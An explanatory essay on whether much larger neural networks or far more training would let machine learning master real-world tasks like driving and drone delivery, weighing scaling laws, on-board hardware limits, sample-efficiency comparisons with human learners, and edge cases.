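# Whether far more scale would let machine learning handle real-world tasks such as driving and drone delivery

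## What the dispute is about

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program learns a skill from examples or practice, without a programmer writing out the rules. Most current work uses neural networks, large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the function's output is good enough for the task. Language models, the networks that read and write text, have improved quickly since about 2018, and much of the improvement came from making them bigger and training them on more text. Driverless cars and delivery drones also depend on neural networks, yet they reached the public years later than companies had promised. Some researchers conclude that present learning methods cannot handle real-world tasks. Others think the same methods would work at a much larger scale, which nobody has yet found worth paying for. A third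 group doubts that learning was ever the main obstacle.

OpenAI's GPT series shows the growth of language models most clearly. A network's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in it. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion, 117 times as many as its predecessor. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had kept a design from early 2018 and trained the network only to predict the next piece of text. Gwern had suspected that the returns to size were already diminishing, but they were not. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in this kind of training. That is six orders of magnitude, or six factors of ten. A driver who crashes every million miles instead of every 100,000 has improved by one.

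When Alyssa Vance wrote *Humans are very reliable agents*, language and image generation had advanced rapidly, but Google's self-driving project had still not reached large-scale deployment thirteen years after it began. Yet driving looks like the easier skill, since a teenager learns it with about 20 hours of practice, as Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

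### The forecasts and the bets

*Autonomy 2.0* (2021) has the subtitle "Why is self-driving always 5 years away?", a complaint that was already old by then. General Motors bought the start-up Cruise for $581 million in 2016. Two years later, as Efrati reported in *Inside Cruise's Bumpy Ride*, Cruise's test cars in San Francisco were still having accidents, or near-accidents in which a person had to grab the wheel. Public talk was of driverless cars within a few years, but a person with direct knowledge of Cruise's technology thought wide use in major cities was more like a decade off. California's regulator did not clear Cruise and its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, to carry paying passengers all over San Francisco until August 2023, as Oreskovic (2023) described in *Autonomous cars are free to roll in San Francisco*.

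In the forum post *Self-driving car bets* (2023), a forecaster who calls himself Paul describes betting at even odds in early 2016 that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because everyone he talked to disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, 50–60% in mid-2017 and under 50% by 2018. He lost, and the first deployment that might have met the bar was Waymo's in Phoenix, in 2022. Readers argued over whether several other cities counted, since Cruise's service in some of them had a waiting list or ran only at night, and some of the bets also required the service to cover more than half of the commutes within a city.

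In July 2023, after the loss, Paul gave a new median of two and a half years for self-driving cars in ten of the fifty largest US cities. Almost three years later, he added a reply under *Self-driving car bets* saying that Waymo's website now listed eleven cities, all among the fifty largest. He thought a few still had waiting lists, and he expected his new forecast to come true slightly late. He had originally given even odds of this happening within seven years, and it took about ten. That is a real miss, but a much smaller one than the phrase "always five years away" suggests.

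Not everyone made the optimistic forecast. Paul had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject in 2016, and the three people he consulted who worked on self-driving cars thought his odds were crazy. *Self-Driving Taxis Scale Up* recounts how its author, a robotics researcher, told a professor on leaving the self-driving industry that such cars were five to ten years away and would probably not be real until the mid-2020s. Chris Urmson, a strong proponent of the technology, gave estimates as long as 30 to 50 years, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. So the failed forecasts came mostly from company promises, headlines and optimistic outsiders. They are good evidence that people who had seen an impressive demonstration misjudged how much work remained. They are weak evidence about what a learning method can do in principle, because the date when a service reaches ten cities also depends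 on permits, on demand (Paul thinks the pandemic set ride-hailing back badly) and on what the parties agree to count. The question of what counts also affected a later wager. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that $7.2 million had been bet on Tesla's robotaxi launch at Polymarket, a prediction market. Tesla had just opened the service, but with hours left the chance that it would meet the market's criteria was close to zero.

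### How a driving system learns

Suppose a trained network, called the policy, is driving a car towards a junction while a cyclist comes up on the right. Many times a second, the policy turns the latest camera and sensor readings into steering, acceleration and braking. A policy can learn to do this in two main ways.

In imitation learning, engineers collect recordings of people driving through junctions like this one. Training then adjusts the parameters until the policy, given the same images, brakes about where the human did. In reinforcement learning, the designers write a scoring rule instead of providing correct actions to copy. The rule might give a reward for clearing the junction, a small penalty for braking hard and a very large one for touching the cyclist. The policy attempts the junction thousands of times with small variations, usually in a simulator, and after each batch the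 training procedure makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely.

Both methods use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training. Gwern gives GPT-3's as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day (86,400 seconds), so the total is about 3 × 10²³ operations. For a driving network, doubling the parameters roughly doubles the arithmetic for each video frame, and doubling the footage doubles the number of frames, so doing both takes about four times as much compute. This training happens once, before the car goes into service. The on-board computer, which runs the policy in real time, has to do its own arithmetic on every trip, and the amount grows with the size of the network, regardless of how long the training took.

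A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. To get one for driving, a team might train several small policies on the same kind of recordings, measure how far each one's predicted path strays from the path the human took, and extend the curve to a policy too expensive to train on a hunch. The usual shape is a power law:

error = floor + a × C⁻ᵇ

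Here C is training compute, a and b are constants fitted to the measurements, and the floor is error that no amount of compute removes. If b were 0.1, for illustration, ten times the compute would multiply the removable error by 10⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.79, and a thousand times the compute would cut it roughly in half. Improvement on such a curve is steady and predictable, but each further step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The curve describes error on recordings. It doesn't show how many crashes a given reduction prevents, because a car's own actions change what it meets next.

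Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Learning to drive is a common example. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least three to four orders of magnitude more data than a teenager, even counting all sixteen years of the teenager's physical experience. The fairness of this comparison is also disputed, since a human learner also starts with whatever evolution supplied, while a network usually starts with random parameters.

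Most deployed driving systems combine imitation, some reinforcement learning and parts that engineers designed by hand. Drones are similar. *Robotics snapshot* (2023), a survey from Princeton, describes the software of the drone maker Skydio as a chain of separate modules, much like that of a driverless car. One module works out the drone's position and motion by solving a least-squares problem, which is classical mathematics and involves no training. Another builds a local map from fisheye cameras that look in every direction, and a third handles planning and control. Deep learning is used for stereo vision, which estimates distance from overlapping images. An end-to-end design, at the other extreme, uses a single network from sensors to steering. People often say that Waymo's approach is less end-to-end than Tesla's. *Self-Driving Taxis Scale Up* calls this true but incomplete, since Waymo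 has also built EMMA, a large network that takes several kinds of input and plans the car's motion.

Because of this mixture, a car's failure at a junction may be due to a hand-written rule or an out-of-date map, in which case it reveals little about what a larger network would have done. *Autonomy 2.0* attributes the slow progress to too much hand-engineering, heavy reliance on road tests and the cost of deploying fleets. The mixture also means that scaling up reinforcement learning is only one proposal among several. A company could instead enlarge the network and feed it more recorded driving, or adapt a model already trained on internet text and images to the road. It could also train a world model, a network that predicts what happens next, and train the policy inside it.

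### Three claims that people run together

When someone remarks that driving "just needs more scale", the remark may contain any of three claims:

- **Size:** a much larger policy, trained by methods already known, would drive well enough.
- **Practice:** far more trial-and-error training would produce a good enough driver, even without a much larger network.
- **Payoff:** whoever did either of these would earn back the cost.

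*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) gives about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EZ-V2, an existing reinforcement learning method, could learn to drive as well as a human from around two years of varied real driving, perhaps with a few ordinary refinements to the training. Two years is very little practice by the industry's standards, so the forecast relies on size. The paper also estimates that running the network would take over a thousand times more memory than Tesla's current on-board hardware has. Someone can therefore believe the size claim and reject the payoff claim, at least at today's prices. The economics are different for the practice claim, because a long training run costs the same whether ten cars or a million use the resulting policy.

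The dispute gets confused when evidence about one claim is taken as evidence about another. In a reply to that post, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, videos and books, then match a human driver after 30 hours of practice. He thinks that if one existed, somebody would have used it already, since it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. The post's author doubts that it would be easier, citing the size of the car's computer as one major reason. Byrnes infers that it can't be done from the fact that nobody has done it, an inference that holds only if doing it would have been affordable.

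There are three positions on these claims. The first is that known methods would learn to drive and to fly deliveries if the networks were much larger or trained for much longer. The second, represented by Byrnes, is that these methods lack an ingredient that human brains have and that more scale will not supply. The third, represented by Vance, is that the main obstacle is reliability, not learning, because average performance is already high but driving requires extreme reliability.

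### Why cars and drones

Driving is a useful test case in this dispute because machines can easily be compared with people. Most adults can drive, companies can record enormous amounts of their driving, and anyone can check results such as miles driven and collisions. Driving has also attracted heavy investment, and *Self-Driving Taxis Scale Up* describes self-driving cars as the most prominent example of scaled-up robot learning. Brooks argues that a car does not need general human intelligence to drive itself. He therefore treats driving as a lower bound on that intelligence, so on his view a method that cannot drive is not close to achieving it.

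Paul's post contains the best reply to Brooks. People evolved to be extremely good at seeing the world and reacting quickly, so what feels effortless to them may be very hard to build (Moravec's paradox). Driving could be as hard to automate as science or engineering, or harder. It is also unusual in how serious the consequences of rare lapses are. A software engineer can test code before anyone relies on it, but a driver makes a long series of snap judgements with no chance to check them. Conclusions about driving may therefore reveal little about office work, though they should apply better to other machines that move among people.

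Delivery drones can help separate the explanations because they use much the same chain of software as cars but work in different conditions. The air holds far less traffic than a city street, which ought to make the learning problem easier. But there are no recordings of millions of ordinary people flying parcels to gardens, so a drone system has less human behaviour to imitate. A drone also has to lift its own computer and battery, so a larger network is a greater burden for it than for a car.

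## The case that much larger models and much more training would be enough

Anyone who thinks that scale would be enough has to explain why driving has lagged so far behind language when both rely on neural networks. The usual explanation is that nobody has put a really large network in charge of a car. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Neural networks improve predictably as they grow and as they train on more data.
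2. The networks that drive cars are tiny compared with large language models, and smaller still compared with a human brain.
3. They are tiny because the policy must run on a computer that fits in the car, and not because larger networks had stopped driving better.
4. The failures so far are therefore failures of small networks, and they reveal little about the learning methods.

This removes some evidence against current methods, but it doesn't show that a larger network would drive well. To argue that it would, supporters rely on how language models have improved with scale and assume that driving networks would improve along a similar curve.

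The case for more practice rests largely on games. AlphaStar, a program that reached Grandmaster rank in the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated about 18 years of human games and then played itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. Samuel Knoche's *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates both figures from the published training details. No car can practise on real roads for 13,300 years, but driving software can practise inside a world model, which is a learned simulator. Dreamer 4, a system from 2025, learned a simulator of the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, practised only inside it, and became the first program to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recordings. Waymo already trains its driving software on billions of simulated miles. Using a network far larger than a car can carry is much closer to an untried idea, and most of the argument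 has been about size.

### The 2020 "overhang" and the question about Tesla

The argument about cars grew out of one about language. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, worried that GPT-3 had revealed an overhang, a period in which people could already build a transformative AI system but haven't because nobody has realised it is possible. When somebody does, the system is far more capable than everyone expected. Jones put GPT-3's cost at about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so any of them could afford $1 billion for a model 100 times larger.

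Jones also checked whether such a model would be too expensive to run. GPT-3 produced about 500 pages of text per dollar, so a model 1,000 times larger would cost about $2 a page, still cheap compared with a human writer. This reasoning doesn't carry over to cars. A language model sits in a datacentre, where many customers share it and can wait a few seconds for an answer. Each car needs its own copy of the driving model on board, because driving decisions must be immediate and a mobile connection may drop out at the wrong moment.

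In a comment on the post, Gwern explained why richer laboratories hadn't already built such models. He said that DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, imitating the brain's modules, while OpenAI was betting that simple methods would become powerful when scaled up. The money needed was trivial next to the investment in Waymo, but he wrote that OpenAI's competitors lacked "the courage of their convictions".

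Another participant noticed that this explanation fitted language better than driving. Tesla's training runs probably cost well over $10 million each by then, yet its cars still couldn't drive themselves. This person had once expected driving to be easier than writing Harry Potter parodies and wondered whether language was special, perhaps because text carries so much information. Someone else pointed out that driving leaves much less room for mistakes. Another commenter argued that language models work because they are huge, and that Tesla can't use huge models because its cars carry small computers. This became the standard scale argument. One reader was sure that somebody would eventually connect a later GPT to a Tesla and let it drive. A sceptic replied that once companies accepted that scaling worked, they would enlarge their driving networks instead.

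Jones was largely right about language. Two years later, a reply in the same thread said that Google's AI laboratories had moved enormously towards scaling. A commenter under *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, about ten times GPT-3's number. The success of scaling in language is the best evidence that a research field can overlook the benefits of larger models for years. It is only indirect evidence about driving, because driverless-car companies had plenty of money for training and still deployed small networks.

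In 2023, a commenter on *Self-driving car bets* made the argument again. The commenter was apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*. He thought the post had left out parameter count. Language models had plenty of room to grow, but Tesla's network had to fit on a single low-power chip, so the company couldn't increase its parameter count even tenfold, let alone a thousandfold. After a rough calculation of power and price, he wondered whether Tesla was making a mistake by not building a computer ten times larger, which he suggested might add "an extra 9 or two of reliability".

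An extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, cuts failures tenfold. If failures fell as a power of network size, gaining one nine from a tenfold increase in size would require an exponent of 1, and gaining two would require an exponent of 2. For language models' prediction error, the exponent is around a third, so a tenfold increase in size roughly halves the part of the error that size can remove. Crashes might fall faster than average error, since a modest gain in judgement could prevent many of them. But Kokotajlo was guessing about the nines, and he said that building the larger computer was not an obvious decision.

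### What fits in 16 gigabytes

Knoche put numbers on the comparison in 2026. Hardware 4, an on-board computer in Tesla's cars, has 16 gigabytes of memory, or 128 billion bits. Engineers can store a parameter in as few as 4 bits, which leaves room for 32 billion parameters. The real limit is lower, because the same memory also has to hold intermediate results and the rest of the driving software. The human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, whose strengths change as a person learns. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is larger by a factor of

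150 trillion ÷ 32 billion ≈ 4,700

The table converts the sizes that matter here into the same units. The third row is the network in Knoche's forecast for driving.

| System | Memory | Parameters at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Hardware 4 | 16 GB | 32 billion |
| Typical server for a large language model (eight H200 chips) | 1,128 GB | about 2.3 trillion |
| Knoche's hypothetical driver | over 16,000 GB | over 32 trillion |
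| Human brain, at one parameter per synapse | 75,000 GB | 150 trillion |

The second row already shows that driving networks are small, without any assumption about brains. A language model's server has about 70 times the memory of the Tesla computer. Knoche also mentions a rumour that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, one of the largest language models, has about 10 trillion parameters, which would be about 300 times the car's limit.

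It is harder to show that model size is limiting progress in driving. Knoche argues that it is by ruling out two other explanations, a shortage of data and the lack of a learned world model. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its supervised system, and both companies train inside a learned world model. World models can be as large as their designers like because they stay in the datacentre, but the policy has to fit in the vehicle. Knoche therefore concludes that the policy's parameter count is probably a binding constraint.

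The argument by elimination leaves out hand-written components and the possibility that driving simply demands more reliability than other tasks. The 16-gigabyte memory figure is also for Tesla's hardware, so it can't explain Waymo's rate of progress. Knoche gives no memory figure for Waymo, which chooses its own computers and sensors and has come closer to his target.

### Is a synapse worth one parameter?

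The factor of 4,700 assumes one synapse equals one parameter, but nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to. A parameter is a single number, while the commenter under *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suspects that describing a synapse takes several, for its strength, its recovery time after firing and its sensitivity to various chemicals. If so, the brain has the equivalent of more than 150 trillion parameters.

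Knoche discusses an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) built a detailed biophysical simulation of one cortical neuron and found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to reproduce its behaviour. A neuron may therefore do much more than the simple weighted sum that an artificial neuron computes. But they didn't run the test in reverse, so the result doesn't show how many biological neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network. The extra computation needed per neuron might also shrink in a larger system.

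Knoche reports a more basic objection from Byrnes, that biological parts have many dynamics that contribute nothing to their function. A physicist's model of a transistor has 22 parameters, but a computer's operation depends only on whether the transistor is on or off. Much of what Beniaguev's network had to reproduce may be irrelevant detail of this kind. If so, one parameter per synapse could be an overestimate for the brain.

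Many artificial vision networks also save parameters by applying the same small edge detector across the whole image, while the visual cortex needs a separate copy for each part of the visual field. Knoche thinks correcting for this changes little, because the early visual areas hold only a few percent of the brain's synapses.

His comparison leaves out a larger correction, for the parts of the brain that driving doesn't use. A driver's brain also stores a language, hundreds of faces and decades of memories, most of which aren't needed at a junction. If one synapse in ten contributes to driving, the gap shrinks from 4,700 times to 470. If one in a hundred does, it is 47 times, and a network of equivalent size would have 1.5 trillion parameters and fit on a single language-model server. Nobody has measured this share. Common sense about roads and people may draw on much of the brain, and a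 teenager may need all of it to learn to drive so quickly. The brain comparison therefore supports a gap of anywhere from tens to several thousand times, and only the higher figures put the experiment out of reach.

### Trading size for data

A size gap would matter most if larger networks could learn from less driving. Knoche's reason for thinking so is a scaling law from language. In their "Chinchilla" paper of 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and fitted the results with a curve of this form:

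error = floor + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the measurements. The first fraction is the error due to limited size, and the second is the error due to limited data. A developer with a fixed amount of computing does best by increasing both N and D together. A lifetime contains only so much experience, but evolution could add synapses if the body could supply the energy they need, so the brain has an enormous N and a small D. A self-driving car has a small N, fixed by its computer, and a large D that grows as the company adds miles. If driving follows such a curve, extra miles can shrink only the data term, and the size term limits how good the car can get until it has a larger computer.

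Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, considers the same idea for language models. If each synapse is about one parameter, then making these models 10 to 100 times larger might make them as sample-efficient as people. He objects that the curve adds separate terms for model size and data, so enlarging the network doesn't reduce the data term. This objection is serious for driving too.

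If β is a third, close to the value for language, and the network becomes so large that its size term vanishes, the data term can grow to the old sum of the two terms without raising the error. If the two terms were equal at the start, the data term can double, and the network reaches the old error with an eighth of the data (2³ = 8). If the size term was nine times the data term, the data term can grow tenfold, and a thousandth of the data is enough. The saving is much larger when the original network is far too small for its data, and Knoche's argument requires driving networks to be well into that condition. That is plausible, because companies have long added data while keeping the same small computers, but only scaling measurements on driving networks can establish it.

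Something other than size might also explain why people learn from so little data. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* rejects two alternatives. Rich sensory input can't be essential, since deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence. Children could in theory learn much faster by choosing their own experiences, but what they choose doesn't look especially informative. Ruling these out strengthens the case for size, but also the case that brains use a better learning algorithm, as Byrnes believes.

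### The 60% forecast

Knoche estimates a 60% chance that a vastly enlarged EZ-V2 would match a human driver after about two years of varied driving. His forecast allows for refinements, which are ordinary techniques for stopping a network from memorising its training examples.

EfficientZero V2 (EZ-V2), published in 2024, learns a model of how its environment responds. Before acting, it samples a few possible actions, predicts what would follow from each and uses most of its computation on the promising ones. It also reanalyzes old experience with its latest model to learn more from it. On a standard set of 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play in each, its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline.

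EZ-V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, mostly fast ones that reward the player constantly. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and depend on long searches, it scored 100, while the human scored about 70,000. In nine games, the human beat every deep reinforcement learning method in the comparison. Driving resembles both kinds of game. Keeping to a lane gives constant feedback, but the events that matter most for safety are so rare that a learner might meet none in two years. The forecast depends on a larger network fixing a weakness that may have more to do with exploration than with size.

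A new network also lacks the knowledge a teenager brings to a first driving lesson. Knoche cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) on how much such knowledge helps. They changed the graphics of a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise objects or tell which surfaces they could stand on. Completion times rose from under two minutes to over twenty, and many players resorted to memorising moves. EZ-V2 would start learning to drive with roughly the same handicap, and would also lack the players' understanding that objects persist and fall. Knoche accepts that researchers still lack some of the ideas needed to teach a network to drive as a person learns to. His 60% figure is for the narrower task of learning to drive from driving alone.

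The scaling curve gives a rough check on the two-year figure. Driving round the clock at 30 miles an hour for two years covers about 525,000 miles, roughly 1/380 of Waymo's total. If Waymo's miles are a crude measure of its data, and the exponent is again a third, that much driving would be enough only if the size term is now at least six times the data term. The forecast could still be right, but only if present driving networks are limited overwhelmingly by their size. Knoche gives no calculation for the 60%, so it is best read as one informed person's judgement. He also doesn't specify how a trial-and-error learner would collect two years of real experience without crashing into people.

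### Whether anything could refute it

The claim that a bigger model would work can't be refuted as it stands, because if a network with a trillion parameters fails, a believer can ask for ten trillion. The same was true of the claim about language in 2020, and people settled it by building the larger models. Knoche's version is easier to test because he specifies a method, a minimum size, an amount of experience and a standard of success. A failed trial would count against his version, but less than one might expect, since he already gives failure a 40% chance.

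Other evidence could come sooner. If driving error stopped falling as networks grew, even with plenty of data, the predictable improvement seen in language models would not extend to driving. A company could also remove the memory limit by testing a large policy in a simulator or by filling the boot of a test car with datacentre chips. If a policy 100 times larger than Tesla's still made the same mistakes at about the same rate, small computers would no longer be a good explanation for them. People usually cite cost as the main reason no one has run such a trial.

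Success with a small network would damage the argument in another way. If a policy that fits in 16 gigabytes drove unsupervised as safely as people do, current learning methods would have been shown to work, but Knoche would have been wrong about what was holding them back. He gives a reason to take this possibility seriously in his own post, where he points out that a trained model can be much smaller than the system that produced it. He thinks even a model with general human-level intelligence might plausibly run on a consumer graphics card. If that is right, a driving policy ought to fit in a car. A company could train a very large driving model in a datacentre and then train a small network to copy it, so the car's memory would limit only how closely the small network could match the large one.

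## The case that current methods lack something scale cannot supply

People who think current methods lack something usually start by comparing self-driving cars with learner drivers. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than a teenager with sixteen years of life and 20 hours of practice. Bigger networks would probably not close that gap, since Patel calculates from the scaling law for language that even unlimited parameters would cut the data a model needs only about tenfold. On this view, most of the gap comes from how brains learn, which researchers have not yet worked out.

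### How large the gap is

Patel doesn't show how he reached his ratio, but the companies' mileage allows a rough check. Sixteen years at sixteen waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. The table converts Waymo's 200 million miles and Tesla's 10 billion into hours, assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour.

| Company | Hours of driving | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 waking years |
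|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

Tesla's total falls within Patel's range. Waymo's is well below it unless simulated driving counts. Waymo has trained on billions of simulated miles, and each billion adds about 360 teenage lifetimes, but a simulator trained on real driving can't supply as much new information as driving on real roads.

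The companies may also have collected far more data than they needed. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is not yet a good driver, while Waymo claims a much better safety record than the average adult's. A fair test of sample efficiency would compare the data each learner needs to reach the same skill, and nobody has published that figure for a driverless car. Patel's ratio is best read as a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The table does show that counting the teenager's childhood shrinks the gap by a factor of nearly 5,000.

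### The same childhood for the machine

Steven Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with everything Waymo has collected. In his thought experiment, the machine therefore first gets 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, and only then 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. Byrnes is confident that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person. He rejects in advance the excuses that the resulting network would be too big for a car's computer and that the training would currently cost too much.

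He is on firm ground about the car's computer, since a laboratory could demonstrate such a learner in a datacentre with a simulated car. The cost of training is harder to judge, but a rough calculation is possible. Eighteen years contain about 380 million waking seconds. Suppose the network receives each second as 1,000 tokens, the small units of data that such models process. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so for a network with a trillion parameters:

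6 × 10¹² × 3.8 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is only about seven times GPT-3's training compute. A model with one parameter for each synapse in the brain would need about a thousand times GPT-3's compute, which would cost roughly $5 billion at the 2020 price. Going over the experience many times would multiply these figures, and running the virtual worlds would add to them. Several companies could still afford the smaller version, so Byrnes can fairly treat the absence of a success as evidence. The evidence would be stronger if someone had seriously tried and failed.

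Even Knoche, who thinks a much larger driving network has a good chance of working, accepts that some ideas are missing. In particular, researchers don't know how to train a world model that keeps learning and applies what it learns to new places. But he expects the missing ideas to resemble existing ones and to need more computing.

Byrnes grants that one could explain the brain's efficiency by treating it as an enormous language model, but he thinks the two differ in too many ways for that explanation to work. Brains keep learning throughout life, while most deployed networks keep the parameters they had at the end of training. He also argues that brains plan with a learned model of the world, that they don't learn by pure imitation as language models do, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like a language model's layers. These differences are real, but it isn't clear which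 of them make brains efficient. Some driving and game-playing systems already use a learned world model, so that alone can't explain the brain's efficiency.

After their long training, language models can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after one example, or follow a programming manual they have read once, somewhat like the end of Byrnes's experiment. Knoche takes this as evidence that current networks learn quickly once they know enough about the world. Patel draws the opposite conclusion from the same models. AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. A model also makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice.

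Both observations are correct, but they describe different kinds of learning. A model can pick up a notation during a conversation without any change to its parameters, but it loses the notation when the conversation ends. Teaching it a lasting skill requires more training, which takes large amounts of data. A learner driver needs a lasting skill, so training is the closer comparison.

### How much prior knowledge explains

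Knoche answers the simple version of the learner-driver comparison by arguing that people never start from nothing. His evidence is a platform-game experiment in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), by Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues. The player moves a small figure across platforms and up ladders, avoiding spikes and a monster, to collect a key and reach a door. The researchers also made other versions, most of which changed only the graphics. Each version had 120 new players, who were told only to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys.

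| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
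| Real objects are hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues are hidden | 20 | 40 |

Players coped fairly well when they couldn't tell a key from a spike. They did much worse when they couldn't tell which blocks were objects, because they no longer knew where to explore. In the hardest version they moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, which suggests that 20 minutes understates the difficulty.

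The redrawn games might have been harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game. It did about as well as on the original version when they hid the objects' meanings, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces. The program needed nearly twice as much practice when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network applied the same visual detectors across the whole screen. That design builds in the assumption that things that look alike behave alike.

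In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Changing the graphics therefore cut the human advantage from about 1,300 times to 600. If people had slowed down elevenfold, as they did in the hardest version of the larger game, they would still have been about 120 times more efficient than the program.

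So the prior knowledge that the experiment removed explains roughly a factor of ten, out of a gap of more than a thousand. The experiment can't settle what explains the rest, because players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The program was also a 2017 design, and later ones need less practice.

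Prior knowledge is a better reply to Patel than to Byrnes, whose imaginary machine has 18 years to acquire it. It answers Byrnes only if people inherit much of what they know. Dubey and colleagues cite research on infants. Babies of two months already expect objects to move as connected wholes, and by five months they group things by similarity, but they recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Players did worst without the knowledge that develops earliest, which makes it plausible that part of this knowledge comes from evolution.

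### What evolution could have supplied

Patel objects that the genome is too small to contain a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, compared with terabytes for a leading AI model. His figure seems to count each of the genome's 3 billion letters as a byte. With only four possible letters, each holds two bits, so the total is about 750 megabytes, which strengthens his argument. The brain has 150 trillion synapses, so the genome has only one bit for every 25,000 of them and can't specify their individual strengths.

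He suggests that evolution instead found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which measure the error a learner tries to reduce. A very short loss function can greatly reduce how much experience a learner needs. A network's layout can do the same, as the program in the platform game showed. Its assumption about similar-looking things takes only a few lines of code. So although the genome is too small to hold memories of roads, it has plenty of room for ways of learning about them.

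This weakens "evolution did it" as a reply from people who believe in scale. If evolution found something compact that makes learning fast, current methods may well lack it, which is close to Byrnes's claim. A large network might learn an equivalent from enough data, but that would not explain why people need so little data.

A different reply is that children receive far more data than the word counts measure, because they see and hear all day. Knoche estimates that by age twelve a child's eyes have sent the brain about fifteen times as much information as the text used to train a leading model. Patel, Byrnes and Gwern all answer that blind people miss nearly all of this data and still have normal intelligence. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer words than the roughly 200 million he allows for a hearing person.

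People can drive without hearing, but not without sight. A learner driver may rely on years of watching things approach, disappear behind other things and come out again. Blind people can become mathematicians, which is good evidence that general intelligence doesn't require this visual experience. It isn't evidence of how much a driver needs.

### Situations that never run out

A model that learns slowly can still be useful. Patel points out that a company trains a model once and then uses it billions of times, so even extremely wasteful training can be worthwhile. The same applies to a fleet of cars that all run one policy. But this works only if the training covers the situations the cars will encounter, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, thinks it never will.

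In August 2023, a week after California's decision on Cruise and Waymo, Marcus argued in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* that the main problem was edge cases, meaning situations outside the ordinary. Machine learning works well when new cases resemble its training data, and more complicated settings contain more surprises. A person who comes across a parade for the first time can reason that there are a lot of people around and stop for a while, but Marcus doubted that a car would. He wrote that "there's always something new" however much data companies use; that week, a driverless car had got stuck in concrete.

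He is surely right that surprises never end, but they can still become rare. Suppose the second most common kind of situation occurs a quarter as often as the most common, the third a ninth as often, and so on for ever. After n encounters, the chance that the next one is of a new kind is then roughly proportional to 1/√n, so a hundred times more driving makes surprises ten times rarer per mile. The real distribution could be much less favourable. Whether scale is enough depends on how quickly surprises become rarer and what a car does when one occurs.

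A growing fleet can meet more surprises each day even if each car meets fewer. Waymo probably drove over 100 million miles between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. If a person drives about 700,000 miles in a lifetime, an event that happens once in a lifetime of driving would happen to Waymo four or five times a week. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reported that by the summer of 2026 the fleet had grown fivefold and covered 15 metropolitan areas, and that edge cases were becoming more common. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described cars that kept meeting situations they were not prepared for. Neither report shows that the rate per mile had risen.

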